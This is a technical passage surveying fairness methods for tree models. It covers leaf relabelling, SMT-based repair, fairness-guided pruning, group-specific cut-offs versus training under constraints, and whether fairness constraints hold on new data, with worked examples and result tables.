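The greedy rule flips A and then B, which leaves a gap of 2 points and costs 1.3 points of accuracy. Flipping A and C would have met the limit exactly for 1.0 point. Qafari and van der Aalst (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Process Mining*, use dynamic programming on rounded numbers instead, which finds approximately the best set. (They apply relabelled trees to company records, to look for causes of delays other than the obvious one, such as the busiest employee.)

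A small example comes from Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*. A tree predicts which of ten people have a high income. It says yes to all six natives and to the only non-native with a degree, who is a man, and no to the three non-natives without one. That is a yes for four of the five men and three of the five women, a gap of 20 points. Flipping the leaf that holds the one man loses one correct answer and closes the gap. The question about degrees then no longer affects any prediction, so the tree can drop it. (The chapter's table gives a reduction of 10 points for this flip, apparently because it divides by all ten people instead of the five in each group.)

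On the Adult dataset, an ordinary tree in the same chapter was 86.0% accurate and had a gap of 16.7 points. Relabelling reduced the gap to zero, with accuracy that Kamiran and colleagues call reasonably high.

Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, choose leaves with the same greedy rule but, instead of flipping each one outright, move its probability p only part of the way:

new p = (1 − λ) · p + λ · (1 − p)

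At λ = 0.3, a leaf with a probability of 0.8 moves to 0.62. At λ = 1 it moves to 0.2. (The paper's example gives 0 for λ = 1, which doesn't match its formula.) The softer edit suits the paper's purpose of generating synthetic training data by drawing labels at random from the leaf probabilities. In a single tree that accepts everyone above 0.5, it would change no decisions until λ passed 0.5, and then change all of them at once.

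### One vote among many

In a forest, flipping a leaf changes only one tree's vote. If the leaf with 30 men and 10 women belongs to one of 101 trees, flipping it changes the forest's decision only for people in the leaf accepted by exactly 51 trees. If at least 60 trees accept each of the 40, the flip has no effect on accuracy or the gap. If the only person in the leaf with exactly 51 votes is a woman, the flip slightly widens the gap. In a forest that averages probabilities, moving this leaf from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers the score of each person in it by about 0.001.

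The effects of flips are also no longer additive. Ten flips in ten trees may leave every prediction unchanged, and an eleventh may then change the vote for a whole set of people. The ratio of gap to accuracy within one tree is therefore only a rough guide to how a flip will affect the forest.

EiFFFeL, the method by Abebe and colleagues, uses the ratio anyway but measures the whole forest after each edit. The user sets the largest acceptable demographic parity gap, ε, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, α.

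1. Among the trees that still have leaves to try, pick the one with the largest gap of its own.
2. Score its leaves by gap reduction per point of accuracy.
3. In the tree-based version, flip every leaf whose flip would narrow that tree's gap, and don't return to the tree. In the leaf-based version, flip only the leaf with the best score.
4. Measure the forest's gap and accuracy. Stop if the gap is at most ε, if the loss of accuracy has reached α or if no trees are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

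(The printed scoring rule has a sign error. It would give the leaf in the example a score of −10 and discard it, because the algorithm keeps only scores of zero or more. Followed literally, it would flip the leaves that widen the gap. The text makes the intention clear.)

The tree-based version is crude because it makes every flip that helps women, even when one flip might be enough to balance a tree that favours men. The tree can then end up strongly favouring women. This may still make the forest fairer by offsetting other trees, but it greatly reduces accuracy. The leaf-based version checks the forest after each flip and can stop much sooner.

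Abebe and colleagues tested both methods on ordinary random forests and on forests whose trees used Kamiran's sum as the split criterion. They compared both methods with Distributed Fair Random Forest, which keeps only trees with small gaps, and with a post-processing method that aims for equalized odds. The table shows the results for a gap limit of 1 point and no limit on accuracy. The parity gap, in points, is in brackets.

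| | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Bank marketing (age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 85% (20) | 69% (30) | 82% (18) |
| EiFFFeL, tree-based | 81% (1) | 44% (1) | 75% (1) |
| EiFFFeL, leaf-based | 81% (0) | 64% (4) | 72% (3) |
| Fair splits, then tree-based | 79% (5) | 60% (1) | 74% (4) |
| Fair splits, then leaf-based | 82% (3) | 68% (23) | 77% (8) |
| Distributed Fair Random Forest | 78% (2) | 58% (2) | 73% (5) |
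| Equalized odds post-processing | 83% (13) | 65% (25) | 82% (4) |

Leaf flipping worked well on Adult. It removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by 4 points, and the forest was still about 6 points more accurate than predicting that everyone is a low earner. When Abebe and colleagues limited the accuracy loss (α) to 1 point, the leaf-based version still closed most of the gap, cutting it from 20 points to 8. Removing the remaining 8 points lowered accuracy by another 3. The tree-based version lost 2 points of accuracy under the same limit, probably because the algorithm checks the limit only after it has flipped a whole tree's leaves.

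On COMPAS, the tree-based version's 44% accuracy is worse than giving everyone the majority prediction, which is right about 55% of the time. Loosening the limit ε to 10 points worked far better. Tree-based flipping on the forest with fair splits then reached a gap of 9 points at 68% accuracy, one point below the ordinary forest's accuracy.

The bank marketing column is hard to trust. Only about 12% of the clients in that dataset accepted the bank's offer, so predicting "no" for everyone should be about 88% accurate with a gap of zero. That beats every entry in the column, including the one for the ordinary forest, and the paper mentions no rebalancing of the data that would explain this.

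On the bank data, the equalized odds method lost the least accuracy and had a gap of only 4 points, although Abebe and colleagues describe it as always worse than its competitors. Its weak results on the other two datasets are unsurprising, because it is designed to equalise error rates and the table reports demographic parity.

Fair splits had mixed effects. On COMPAS, the forest with fair splits and leaf-based flipping had a 23-point gap regardless of the limit. Abebe and colleagues advise against fair splits on average, because trees grown without them have a richer set of leaves to edit.

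### FairRepair: changing as few decisions as possible

Relabelling judges each flip of a leaf's label by how much accuracy it loses, but an organisation that already uses a model may care more about how many people's decisions change. In the example, flipping the leaf lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but changes the decision for 4% of all applicants.

*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairRepair, a tool that minimises the second number. Its approach comes from software that repairs bugs in programs. It uses an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The fairness limit is a ratio of approval rates, as in the 80% rule.

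1. FairRepair divides each leaf by sensitive group. The leaf with 30 men and 10 women becomes two leaves with separate labels.
2. It calculates the smallest share of people whose decisions would have to change. Suppose the groups are of equal size and the tree approves 50% of men and 30% of women. Raising women's rate to 40% changes the decision for 5% of all applicants. Lowering men's rate to 37.5% would also meet the 80% rule but would change 6.25%. The minimum is therefore 5%.
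3. The solver looks for a set of flips that meets the ratio and changes at most α times the minimum. (This α is a different quantity from EiFFFeL's.) With α = 1.2, it may change up to 6% of decisions. Among the sets that qualify, it prefers the one with the fewest flipped leaves.
4. If no set qualifies, FairRepair adds a question that splits one of the leaves, and tries again. Once no leaf can be split any further, it gradually raises the permitted number of changes.

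The process always ends with a tree that meets the ratio on the data it received, because approving everyone is a solution. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the repair changes at most α times as many decisions as the best possible repair, a guarantee that greedy relabelling lacks.

For a forest, the solver's conditions include the majority vote. A person's decision depends on which path they take in every tree, so the number of possible combinations of paths can be very large. One forest in the FairRepair paper had 30 trees with 6,000 paths each. FairRepair therefore considers only the combinations that at least one person in the data reaches. If flipping leaves isn't enough, it picks the combinations whose decision should change and adds a special leaf for each one to just enough trees to change the majority vote, because flipping a leaf in one tree may not change the forest's decision.

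Repairing a tree took an average of under five minutes on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records. Zhang and colleagues report that the repaired models kept the accuracy of the originals on Adult and German Credit.

The drawback of dividing leaves by group is that the repaired model must know each applicant's sex, and a man and a woman who are identical in every other feature can get different decisions. Zhang and colleagues defend this with an example in which 80% of men have one level of education and 80% of women have another. A tree that splits only on education can then meet the ratio only by approving both levels or neither. This is a fair point about what the data allow, but requiring each applicant's sex gives up one of the main attractions of editing leaves.

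### Pruning for fairness

Removing part of a tree can also make it fairer. C4.5 normally prunes a finished tree from the bottom up, replacing a subtree with a single leaf, or with its most common branch, if this lowers the estimated error. Bagriacik and Otero (2025), in *Fairness-Guided Pruning of Decision Trees*, add the parity gap among the people who reach the subtree. They tested three rules:

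- The fairness rule ignores error and prunes if the replacement has a smaller gap.
- The product rule prunes if the gap multiplied by the estimated error is smaller.
- The joint rule prunes only if the gap is smaller and the error is no larger.

A threshold t sets how large the improvement must be. At t = 0.8, the gap (or the product) must fall by at least 80%. A higher threshold means less pruning. A leaf gives everyone who reaches it the same prediction, so a fairness test with no threshold tends to prune nearly everything. Many of the trees at t = 0 had only one node.

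The tests used ten-fold cross-validation on 19 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They also included Kamiran's relabelling with a gap limit of 1 point. Two combinations, both with sex as the sensitive attribute, show the range of results. A minus sign means the gap favours women.

| | Adult: accuracy | AUC | Gap (points) | Dutch census: accuracy | AUC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
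| Ordinary pruning | 85.7% | 0.758 | 17.7 | 72.7% | 0.727 | 42.7 |
| Fairness rule, t = 0.8 | 80.3% | 0.584 | 2.9 | 69.0% | 0.694 | 11.6 |
| Product rule, t = 0.8 | 80.3% | 0.584 | 3.0 | 70.9% | 0.714 | 18.6 |
| Joint rule, t = 0.8 | 85.7% | 0.759 | 17.9 | 72.7% | 0.727 | 43.6 |
| Relabelling | 73.0% | 0.798 | −6.8 | 79.5% | 0.771 | −0.6 |

The fairness rule worked well on the Dutch census, where it reduced the gap by 31 points and accuracy by 3.7 points, leaving an easy-to-read tree of about six nodes. On Adult, it produced a tree with the same accuracy, AUC and gap as FFTree's two-node tree, which barely separated high earners from low earners. The joint rule kept both the accuracy and the gap of ordinary pruning.

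The fairness rule at t = 0.8 gave an AUC below 0.52 in six of the 19 combinations, compared with three for ordinary pruning. To avoid rewarding such trees, Bagriacik and Otero give the worst rank to any method whose trees average fewer than 1.5 nodes. More studies should take this precaution, although a nearly useless tree with two nodes still passes.

Their results for relabelling show that the greedy rule can overshoot badly. The unedited tree for Adult was 84.5% accurate and favoured men by 14.5 points. Relabelling with a limit of 4 points reduced the gap to 3.3 points and accuracy to 80.7%. With a limit of 3 points or less, the gap reversed and accuracy fell to 73.0%, lower than if the tree had labelled everyone a low earner. When the groups were people under 25 and everyone else, relabelling turned a gap of 17.9 points against the young into one of 43.5 points in their favour, and accuracy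 fell to 39.8%. The greedy rule checks only whether the disadvantage to one group has fallen below the limit. Rejecting any flip that would push the gap past the limit in the other direction would prevent these failures.

The table is a poor basis for choosing between pruning and relabelling, because the two started from different trees. The Dutch census tree that Bagriacik and Otero relabelled was 80.6% accurate with a gap of 13.4 points before any editing. Relabelling it cost 1.2 points of accuracy and nearly closed the gap, which is a better result than any of the pruning rules achieved, but it also had much less to correct. (Some of the data may have errors too. On records from a Brazilian university, the C4.5 tree favours men by 31 points, while the tree for relabelling, with almost the same accuracy, favours women by 59. One of them may have the groups or outcomes the wrong way round.)

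Other methods edit trees by more thorough search. According to Bagriacik and Otero's review, FADE (Kanamori and Arimura, 2021) uses integer programming to find the edited tree closest to the original that meets a demographic parity limit. A 2024 method by Hort, Zhang, Sarro and Harman prunes parts of a tree at random and looks for versions that improve both accuracy and fairness. Its search took 2,500 iterations in each of 30 runs.

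### Who loses when a leaf flips

Flipping a leaf to "refuse" rejects people whom the original tree accepted based on the data. In the example, 22 of the 40 people in the leaf repaid their loans, and the edited tree would refuse all of them. Ten of the 40 are women, the group the edit is meant to help. Women's acceptance rate falls by 2 points, and the gap narrows only because men's rate falls by more.

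The mirror image of that leaf is labelled "refuse" and holds 10 men and 30 women, of whom 18 repaid and 22 defaulted. Flipping it also lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and narrows the gap by 4 points, so the greedy rule ranks the two flips equally. But this flip raises women's acceptance rate by 6 points and men's by 2, and the lender bears the cost of 22 loans that will go bad.

Kamiran and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the records may themselves result from discrimination, in which case accuracy measured against them overstates the harm of flipping a leaf's label. They add that reproducing the discrimination may be illegal.

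This reply is convincing when the labels are past decisions, such as whom a company hired. It is weaker when the labels are outcomes, because the 22 people in the first leaf did repay. Even when past decisions were biased, the reply is a better reason to accept women who were underrated than to refuse men, unless the men were also overrated. Kamiran and colleagues also acknowledge that if a difference in education explains part of a difference in pay, the gap isn't necessarily all discrimination.

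Qafari and van der Aalst faced a version of this problem when searching for the causes of delays, where flipping a leaf from "on time" to "late" would produce reports of delays that never happened. They therefore allow flips in one direction only. A lender could likewise flip leaves only from "refuse" to "accept", so that nobody whom the original tree accepted loses a loan. With fewer flips available, the tree may not meet the fairness limit. A forest under the same restriction has more leaves to try because it has many trees.

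## Does training under a constraint beat adjusting thresholds afterwards?

A lender can leave a trained forest unchanged and use a different score cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in 2016, in the paper that introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. The adjustment takes seconds and works with any model that produces scores. Many later papers propose more elaborate methods, and researchers disagree about whether any of them does better.

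### One cut-off per group

Suppose a forest gives 400 past applicants one of three scores:

| Score | Group a: repaid | Group a: defaulted | Group b: repaid | Group b: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the true positive rate is 80% in group a and 60% in group b. Lowering group b's cut-off to 0.3 approves 50 more people, 20 of whom repaid. Both rates are then 80%, so equal opportunity holds. Errors rise from 95 to 105, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

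This works because the forest separates the people at 0.4 from those at 0.2. A smaller forest might give all of them the same score, about 0.27. The lender could then only get true positive rates of 0%, 80% or 100% in group a and 0%, 60% or 100% in group b. The two groups' rates would match only if the lender approved nobody or everybody.

The lender can still reach equality by making some decisions at random. Refusing a random quarter of group a's high scorers adds the fewest errors, 15, while approving a random half of group b's low scorers would add 35. So equality adds more errors with the coarser forest, and the lender reaches it by refusing 20 people in group a who would have repaid instead of approving 20 in group b.

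Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity never requires randomized decisions if the rates change continuously as the cut-off moves. In small tree models the rates jump, because these models produce few distinct scores. A tree of depth 2 produces at most four, and ten trees that vote yes or no produce at most eleven. A forest that averages the leaf probabilities of several hundred trees usually produces so many distinct scores that the rates change almost continuously.

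Equalized odds can need randomness even with perfectly fine scores, because two rates must match at once. Say that approving 70% of those who would repay means approving 20% of defaulters in group a but 35% in group b, where the features are less informative. The lender can't improve the scores for group b, so the decisions for group a have to get worse. One way is to use two cut-offs for group a:

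- Above the strict cut-off are 55% of group a's repayers and 10% of its defaulters. The lender approves them all.
- Between the two cut-offs are the other 45% of repayers and 75% of defaulters. The lender approves a third of them at random.
- Below the lax cut-off are the remaining defaulters, and the lender refuses them.

The true positive rate is 55 + 15 = 70% and the false positive rate is 10 + 25 = 35%, as in group b. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive because a lender can do better only by collecting data that predict well for every group. But it is still hard to justify to the people in the middle band.

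### Why waiting can cost nothing

If the score is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group, the best fair classifier can always be built after training from the score and the group alone. Among women with a score of 0.6, for example, exactly 60% repay, and no feature can further separate those who will repay from those who won't. Any fair classifier, however it was trained, can therefore be replaced by one that gives each applicant the decision the original made for a randomly chosen person with the same group and score. On average, the replacement has the same accuracy as the original, and the same approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in every group.

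That is Hardt and colleagues' proof in outline, and it covers all four fairness definitions. Later work found the exact form of the best classifier. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives a separate cut-off for each group under several definitions, and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) does so when a limited demographic parity gap is allowed. *FairRR* (2024) gives formulas which, rearranged for a model that favours group a, are:

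- Demographic parity: ½ + t / (2s_a) for group a and ½ − t / (2s_b) for group b, where s is the group's share of all applicants.
- Equal opportunity: q_a / (2q_a − t) for group a and q_b / (2q_b + t) for group b, where q is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay.

The number t sets the penalty on the gap, as the Lagrange multiplier λ does in the reductions approach. With two groups of equal size and t = 0.2, the cut-offs for demographic parity are 0.7 and 0.3, the same ones a perfect learner reaches in the reductions approach at λ = 0.2. With ideal scores, then, adjusting thresholds finds the same two cut-offs faster than retraining a model dozens of times. In the table above, q is 0.25 for both groups, and t = 0.15 gives equal opportunity cut-offs of 0.71 and 0.38, which produce the same decisions as 0.5 and 0.3.

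A real forest only estimates the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues prove that using these estimates adds at most 2√2 · d to the error, where d is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, between the share of people whose forest score is above the cut-off and the share whose true probability is above it. If d is 2 percentage points, the extra error is at most 5.7 points. This bound is reassuring in principle, but it's larger than many of the accuracy differences between fairness methods.

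### Why waiting can cost almost everything

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* where correcting a model after training fails completely. In a version with loans, half of applicants repay. Of those who repay, 90% belong to group a and 80% have a good credit record. Of those who default, 90% belong to group b and 80% have a bad record. Among people with the same outcome, credit record is unrelated to group.

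The most accurate yes/no classifier approves everyone in group a and refuses everyone in group b, which is right 90% of the time. Anyone who corrects it afterwards sees only the group and a decision that repeats the group, so they can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which is 50% accurate. But a classifier that used only the credit record would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be 80% accurate.

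The failure disappears if the model reports probabilities:

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 97% | 69% |
| Group b | 31% | 3% |

A cut-off of 80% for group a and 20% for group b approves exactly the people with good records. The model lost the information when it turned its probabilities into decisions, and Hardt's result applies only before that step. Woodworth and colleagues agree that the result holds for a model of unrestricted form that minimises squared error or any other strictly convex loss. The ordinary loss in gradient boosting is strictly convex.

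They also show that probabilities are not enough if the model has to be very simple. A linear model that may use only one feature will choose group membership, and no cut-off can recover the information in the credit record it ignored. A tree with a single split would do the same, but a second split would fix the problem. So the two theorems don't conflict. Adjusting thresholds after training loses nothing when the scores are accurate probabilities from a sufficiently flexible model and the lender can use the group. It can lose a great deal when the model outputs only decisions or is too simple to use the information a fair classifier needs.

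Fair trees of depth 2 or 3 have at most eight leaves, and so at most eight distinct scores, which gives few thresholds to choose from when adjusting them after training. This may be part of why Jo and colleagues' optimal fair trees beat relabelled greedy trees of the same depth, although some of that lead must come from the exact search.

### Unprocessing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested which situation is typical of real tabular data. Both had a stake in the answer, since Hardt helped invent group cut-offs and Cruz led the work on FairGBM, one of the competing methods.

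They argue that two mistakes spoiled earlier comparisons. Researchers typically set group cut-offs to reach exact equality but allowed rival methods a gap of a few points, which let those methods keep more accuracy. Researchers also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better just because its underlying model was better. In *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025), for example, neural networks trained with a fairness penalty did worse on Adult than a post-processed CatBoost model, mainly because CatBoost was much better to begin with.

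For the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that finds the most accurate group cut-offs when the false and true positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most r. Each group's rates must be achievable with its scores. Allowing a gap can also remove the need for random decisions. In their illustration, exact equality requires them but a tolerance of 5 points does not.

They address the second problem with unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a constraint and chooses the group cut-offs that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary boosted model is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points and a constrained one is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither beats the other on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model to only 81%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model should then be at least 80%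 accurate when its own cut-offs are adjusted to bring its gap down to 5 points. Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model, because its scores are accurate within each group and the same cut-off therefore maximises accuracy in all of them.

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. They trained gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression without a fairness method, with each of two pre-processing methods, and with exponentiated gradient. They also trained all but the neural networks with grid search, and FairGBM was the twentieth combination. They trained 50 versions of each combination with random settings, giving 1,000 models per test. There were 11 tests: five census tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with only white and black people, and a health survey of 49,075 people.

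In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to meet a series of limits on the equalized odds gap, spaced one point apart, and measured the results on new data.

| Census task | People | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting |
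| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with a correlation remover |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with a correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search |

In all 11 tests, the model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every gap between groups, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM were the next best. Group cut-offs and FairGBM each added little to the training time of ordinary boosting, whereas exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long.

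This is the strongest evidence available on the question, and it goes against Cruz's own method. But on three of the five tasks in the table, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, whose fairness Cruz and Hardt then undid. (The correlation remover removes the features' linear correlation with race before training.) Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may benefit from the extra computation they use. The best approach was to find the most accurate scores by any means, including training with a fairness method, and then set cut-offs.

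With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap of under 1 point on two of the five tasks, so there was almost nothing to correct. On the health survey, the confidence intervals were so wide that matching the other methods means little. Cruz and Hardt note that scores may be further from the true probabilities on small datasets like the survey. All the tests used equalized odds, so they provide no direct evidence about demographic parity.

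### Did the rival papers compare like with like?

Papers that propose in-processing methods usually say the opposite. Shilova and colleagues call post-processing "in general suboptimal" because it works on a frozen model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says in-processing typically gives the best trade-off because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. This view is plausible for small models, but for flexible ones it contradicts the theorem above unless group membership is unavailable.

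Few of these papers test the claim. Hort and colleagues counted the comparisons in 184 in-processing papers and found that only 51 included a post-processing method, while 66 included no other fairness method. OT-FairBoost's best result, on equalized odds, also lacks a comparison with a post-processing method.

Islam and colleagues tested pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods, and concluded that post-processing was fast but too simple to balance accuracy against fairness well. The other two gave more control, but often missed their fairness targets when the training data contained errors. Post-processing's lack of control may partly reflect the software of the time. According to Cruz and Hardt, popular packages had no efficient way to set thresholds for an approximate limit on error rates.

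A more serious problem is that the methods often use different information. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that a benchmark must account for when each method needs the sensitive attribute, because a method that needs it for every prediction is often unusable in practice. Group-specific cut-offs need it for every prediction, but FairGBM doesn't. Cruz and Hardt's result therefore shows that cut-offs are enough for a lender who is allowed to use group membership in its decisions, but not whether FairGBM is the best remaining option for a lender who isn't.

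Post-processing without the group is possible, though. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives one algorithm for both situations. For demographic parity, the rule without the group works out as: approve an applicant if

2p − 1 > λ · (g_a / s_a − g_b / s_b)

where p is the probability of repayment, g_a and g_b are the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each group, judging by the other features, and s_a and s_b are the groups' shares of all applicants. With equal groups and λ = 0.2, someone who is certainly in group a needs a 70% chance of repaying. Someone who is 75% likely to be in group a needs 60%, and someone whose features give no clue needs 50%.

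A lender that doesn't use the group at prediction must train a second model to guess it. Finding λ is also harder. The gap may not shrink steadily as λ rises, so the lender has to try a grid of values. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024), which also avoids using the group at prediction, notes that most post-processing methods are not directly comparable in this setting.

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, made a comparison with equal information. They trained XGBoost against an adversary, much as Grari and colleagues had done. They also trained an ordinary XGBoost model and then a second one that adjusts its scores. The adjuster stays as close as it can to the original predictions while making the group hard for the adversary to guess, and it never sees the true outcomes. At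 nearly equal rates of favourable predictions, the two approaches differed in accuracy by at most 0.07 points on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. (The paper calls its target equalized odds, but it measures the ratio of favourable prediction rates.)

This suggests that training under a constraint has no great advantage even when neither method gets extra information, but the evidence is thin. On German Credit, both fair models were about as accurate as labeling everyone a good risk. On Adult, the ordinary model never predicted a high income for a woman and was only 80.4% accurate, well below what boosted trees usually achieve there. The adversary was a logistic regression, which misses many differences between groups.

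### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks don't clearly support in-processing. In *FairRF* (2026), random forests with what appears to be equalized odds post-processing did best on a measure that combines both error rates, while reweighting with logistic regression did best on demographic parity. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy. Exponentiated gradient improved fairness consistently, but less than pre-processing and post-processing did, and grid search was unreliable. Exponentiated gradient also kept more of the models' usefulness, so it may simply have stopped at a different point on the same trade-off. Unprocessing is meant to clear up this kind of confusion.

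Combining the two approaches doesn't seem to help much either. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under an equalized odds constraint until the gap fell below a set level, then applied post-processing. On census incomes and Brazilian exam results, the combination's results were generally between those of the two methods used alone.

### Aligning whole score distributions

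Group cut-offs equalise rates at one decision point, whereas score alignment changes the scores so that demographic parity holds at any single cut-off the lender later chooses. Like OT-FairBoost, it pairs people by percentile, but it does so after training. If the 70th percentile is a score of 0.8 in group a and 0.6 in group b, and the groups are of equal size, everyone at that percentile moves to 0.7. With unequal groups, the new score is an average weighted by group size. The new scores follow the Wasserstein barycentre, the common distribution that requires the least total squared movement of scores. Applicants keep their order within each group. Shilova and colleagues compared this method, Wasserstein post-processing, with OT-FairBoost. It requires each person's group at prediction time. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) gives a method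 for numerical predictions that does not need the group, and that can also handle several sensitive attributes and allow a limited gap between groups. Small forests are again a problem because they give many people the same score. People with tied scores share a range of percentiles, so score alignment has to break the ties at random.

### Forests need fresh data for their cut-offs

Choosing cut-offs on the same data used to train a forest can make it less fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a standard tool for setting group cut-offs, to models from several fields. The table shows the demographic parity gap on new data for two random forests, in percentage points. The starting gap for health care was 8.9 in the first experiment and 8.6 in the second.

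| | No adjustment | Cut-offs from training data | Cut-offs from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' maths results | 23.5 | 36.3 | 0.7 |
| Use of health care | 8.9 / 8.6 | 25.3 | 3.7 |

The forests had almost memorised their training data, with accuracies of 100% and 99.6%, so their scores on it were very different from their scores for new people. Logistic regression and gradient boosting memorised less, and for them held-out data gave smaller improvements than training data did. The maths dataset has only 395 students, so the fall to 0.7 points is probably partly due to chance, but one would expect a fall. Cruz and Hardt avoided the problem by setting their cut-offs on separate validation data. A lender with too little data to set some aside can score each past applicant using only the trees whose random samples left that person out.

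## Does fairness reached in training hold on new data?

A random forest with fully grown trees can satisfy an equal opportunity constraint without becoming fairer. The forest classifies nearly every training case correctly, so both groups have a true positive rate close to 100% and the constraint has no gap to reduce. On new data, the groups' true positive rates might be 80% and 60%.

### When the constraint has nothing to do

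Forests memorise their training data because of how they sample it. Each tree usually trains on a random sample that contains about 63% of the cases, and a fully grown tree keeps splitting until every leaf has a single label. About 63% of the trees therefore vote for an applicant's recorded outcome simply because they have seen it. That is a majority even if all the other trees disagree. (The exception is people with identical features and different outcomes.)

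No method that measures error rates on the training data can correct a forest that has memorised that data. The reductions approach would find no violation and return the unconstrained forest. In a boosted model that has memorised its data, the Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero.

Demographic parity behaves differently because it does not depend on whether predictions are correct. If 60% of the men and 45% of the women in the training records repaid, a forest that reproduces those records has a 15-point gap in approval rates, so the constraint still applies. But a flexible forest can close the gap in the training data while hardly changing decisions for new applicants. With 500 women in the data, it could do so by approving 75 who defaulted, giving them leaves of their own.

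The clearest experiments on this problem used neural networks. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for treating blond men and blond women differently. In a small network, the penalty cut the gap in false negative rates on new photographs from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest network, which could fit its training data perfectly, it cut the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6 points.

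Keeping the large network from fitting its training data perfectly made the penalty useful again. Veldanda and colleagues compared error rates after setting a cut-off for each group to keep the gap within 10 points. The largest network's error rate was 5.8% without the penalty, 6.1% with it, and 4.7% with both the penalty and early stopping. "Flooding", which reverses training whenever the loss gets too low, worked as well as early stopping on this dataset but helped little on a second one.

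Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, tested another remedy on tabular data. They fitted the model to one half of the training data and set the Lagrange multipliers on the other half, so the multipliers reflect the model's errors on people it was not fitted to. Because there are only a few multipliers, they can overfit only slightly, however complex the model is.

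The table shows the results for two neural networks. On Adult, each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 80% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, no group's true positive rate could be more than 5 points above the overall rate. The violation is the number of points by which the worst group missed its limit, and a negative number means every group met its limit.

| | Adult: violation in training | On new data | Error on new data | COMPAS: violation in training | On new data | Error on new data |
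|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.7 | 7.5 | 15.6% | 0.4 | 4.6 | 35.3% |
| Constraint on all training data | 0 | 1.1 | 15.6% | −0.5 | 3.8 | 35.3% |
| Multipliers set on held-out half | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9% | −0.3 | 0.4 | 37.8% |

On COMPAS, the unconstrained network had a violation of only 0.4 points in training, so the constraint had almost no effect and most of the violation on new data remained. Fitting the multipliers on held-out data nearly removed that violation. On Adult, the constraint on positive predictions was active from the start and carried over fairly well to new data. Fitting the multipliers on held-out data raised the error rate on both datasets, at least partly because the network had half as much data to learn from.

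Some large networks do stay fair on new data. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) reports that an equal opportunity constraint clearly improved fairness on new COMPAS data. *Equal Improvability* (2022), which defines fairness by how easily rejected people could win approval, reports no overfitting of its constraint. A network with many parameters may still be far from memorising noisy labels.

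For forests, the argument rests on reasoning, since there seems to be no published test of an equal opportunity constraint on fully grown trees. The remedies should carry over easily, though:

- Out-of-bag predictions, which use only the trees that did not see a person (about 184 out of 500), can measure the gap during training as well as set cut-offs afterwards.
- The reductions approach and FairGBM could both measure the gap on held-out data when they update their multipliers.
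- Limiting the depth of the trees, or requiring at least 50 people in each leaf, prevents the model from memorising individuals.

Shallow trees seem to keep their fairness on new data. The optimal trees of depth 3 were trained with a demographic parity limit of 5 points, and their gaps on new people exceeded it by at most 0.1 points in Adult, the Dutch census and COMPAS.

### How precisely can anyone measure a gap?

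Even a perfectly fair model will usually show a gap on a finite test set. If each group has n people with a positive outcome and a true positive rate of p, the measured gap has a 95% margin of about

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 positives per group and a rate of 70%, the margin of error is 9 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,000 positives per group.

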